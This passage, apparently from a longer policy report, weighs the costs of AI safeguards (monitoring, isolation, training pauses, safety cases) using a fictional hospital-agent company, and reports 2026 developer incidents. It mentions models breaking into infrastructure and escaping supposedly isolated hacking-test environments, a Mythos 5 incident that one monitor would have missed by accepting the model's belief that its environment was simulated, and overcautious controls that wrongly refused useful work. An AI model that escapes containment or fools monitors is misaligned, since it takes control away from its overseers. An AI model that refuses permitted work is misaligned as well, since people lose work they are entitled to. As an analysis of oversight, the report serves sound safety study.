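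A central research question in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* is how well such measurements apply to unfamiliar situations. In one study it describes, models that scored better on a test generally did better in production too, although some behaved differently in the two settings. Such tests can help a company choose the better of two models, but they are much less useful for determining whether the chance of a severe failure is 0.1 or 3 percent.

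### What the safeguards cost

The clearest published figure is for monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as running the monitored models, although this varies a lot between tasks. OpenAI's system first uses classifiers to inspect the model's internal activity, then passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing.

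Suppose the fictional company spends $100 million a year on computing, so monitoring costs $20 million. If monitoring stopped half of all attacks, the break-even probability would be 0.4 percent. The company should buy monitoring if the agents have only their safety training, since the mean chance is then 0.68 percent, but not if the agents are already isolated and the mean chance is 0.068 percent.

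False alarms add to the cost because every request a safeguard wrongly refuses is useful work lost. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI made the first controls on its long-running model deliberately cautious, then adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. If false alarms stopped 2 percent of the fictional agents' useful work, the company would lose $10 million a year, on top of the $20 million computing bill for monitoring.

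Stopping work to repair safeguards can also be expensive. Both developers stopped work for this reason in 2026, mostly during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success.

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All changes to the tasks used in reinforcement learning | About a month from April |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | After the incidents, until partners adopted new precautions |
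| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some tasks |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold in late August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |

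Most of these pauses were narrower than a halt to development. Anthropic's summer pause covered only higher-risk tasks, and OpenAI continued smaller training runs while its largest was on hold. The companies also diverted staff time. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features for a time.

Neither company's account estimates what the delays cost. For the fictional company, a two-week pause would forfeit about $19 million of its $500 million in yearly benefits. The pause would be worthwhile if the repairs lowered the chance of an attack during the rest of the year by at least about 0.19 percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible if training has failed and the chance is 3 percent, but impossible if the chance is only 0.1 percent.

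### When a control leads to riskier deployment

A company that feels well protected may take more risks, which economists call risk compensation. After buying isolation, the fictional company might connect its agents to more systems inside the hospitals, let them work without supervision, or stop paying for other safeguards.

The 2026 incidents offer suggestive evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI both ran hacking tests with reduced safeguards in environments that were supposed to be isolated. They also reduced the safeguards because filters that block hacking would have prevented them from measuring what the models could do. But this made an open connection or an escape more dangerous. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure in such tests could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

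Risk compensation changes what a control is worth. Let k be the number of times more dangerous the deployment becomes, before counting the control's own protection. With p as the original chance, r as the share of attacks the control stops and L as the loss, the control prevents

pL × [1 − k(1 − r)]

of expected loss. For isolation at the mean chance, this is $61.2 million if the company changes nothing else. It falls below the $50 million price once the deployment becomes about 2.6 times as dangerous. If the deployment becomes ten times as dangerous, isolation prevents nothing on balance.

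The company may still benefit overall. If riskier use makes the deployment five times as dangerous but brings another $100 million in benefits, the expected loss with isolation is $34 million instead of the $6.8 million a regulator might have expected. After paying for isolation, the company and the public together are $84 million better off than under the original deployment with ordinary training. But the extra benefit goes largely to the company and its customers, while expected deaths fall from 6.8 to 3.4 a year rather than to 0.7.

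The result is much worse if the company also overestimates the control. Suppose isolation stops only half of the attacks by agents whose training has failed, and the deployment is again five times as dangerous. The mean chance of an attack becomes 1.54 percent, more than twice what it was with no isolation. The worst case may also be worse, because agents connected to more hospitals could kill more than 1,000 people.

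A company can make the same mistake with training. If it gives up isolation because its agents passed the imperfect test described earlier, the mean chance of an attack is about 0.33 percent, nearly five times the chance with isolation for everyone. Under the expected-cost rule, the company should still give up isolation, because doing so saves $13.9 million, not counting the price of the test. To get the full 90 percent reduction from isolation, a regulator would have to require it and also limit how the company uses the agents.

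### Safety cases that cover both

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most capable models. OpenAI hopes the documentation will eventually meet the standard of a safety case, but accepts that it will be difficult to make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

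OpenAI's proposal treats alignment training, containment and monitoring as parts of one argument. Developers would avoid rewarding models for cheating, attack their own containment to find gaps, and watch for harmful actions during training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers would keep records that agents can't alter, so that investigators could trust those records after an incident. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says that several senior managers would review each safety case and any of them could veto the run. Training would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

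Outsiders may be able to check some of this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. An outside assessment should help because managers who want a model finished have a reason to accept a weak safety case.

The fictional case shows when paying for several layers makes sense. If isolation works as assumed, the remaining expected loss is only $6.8 million at the weighted mean, so no further safeguard can be worth more than that under the expected-cost rule. If isolation stops only half of the attacks by agents whose training has failed, $30.8 million remains, and another layer could be worth several times as much as in the first case. That layer would have to work even when training has failed, which rules out extra training of the kind in the table. Monitoring might qualify,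 but Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated.

The proposal covers reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model, which the fictional company has to decide about. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a different balance at that stage. OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows less about a model's alignment and can keep the model off the internet. As models gain wider access, alignment and controls in the surrounding system become more important.

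This change is partly due to price. A hospital agent that can't contact suppliers, laboratories or other hospitals may be safe but not very useful. If the work lost this way raised the cost of isolation from $50 million to more than $58.6 million, extra training would become the cheapest option at the weighted mean. A company that minimised its worst expected cost would keep choosing isolation until it cost $270 million.
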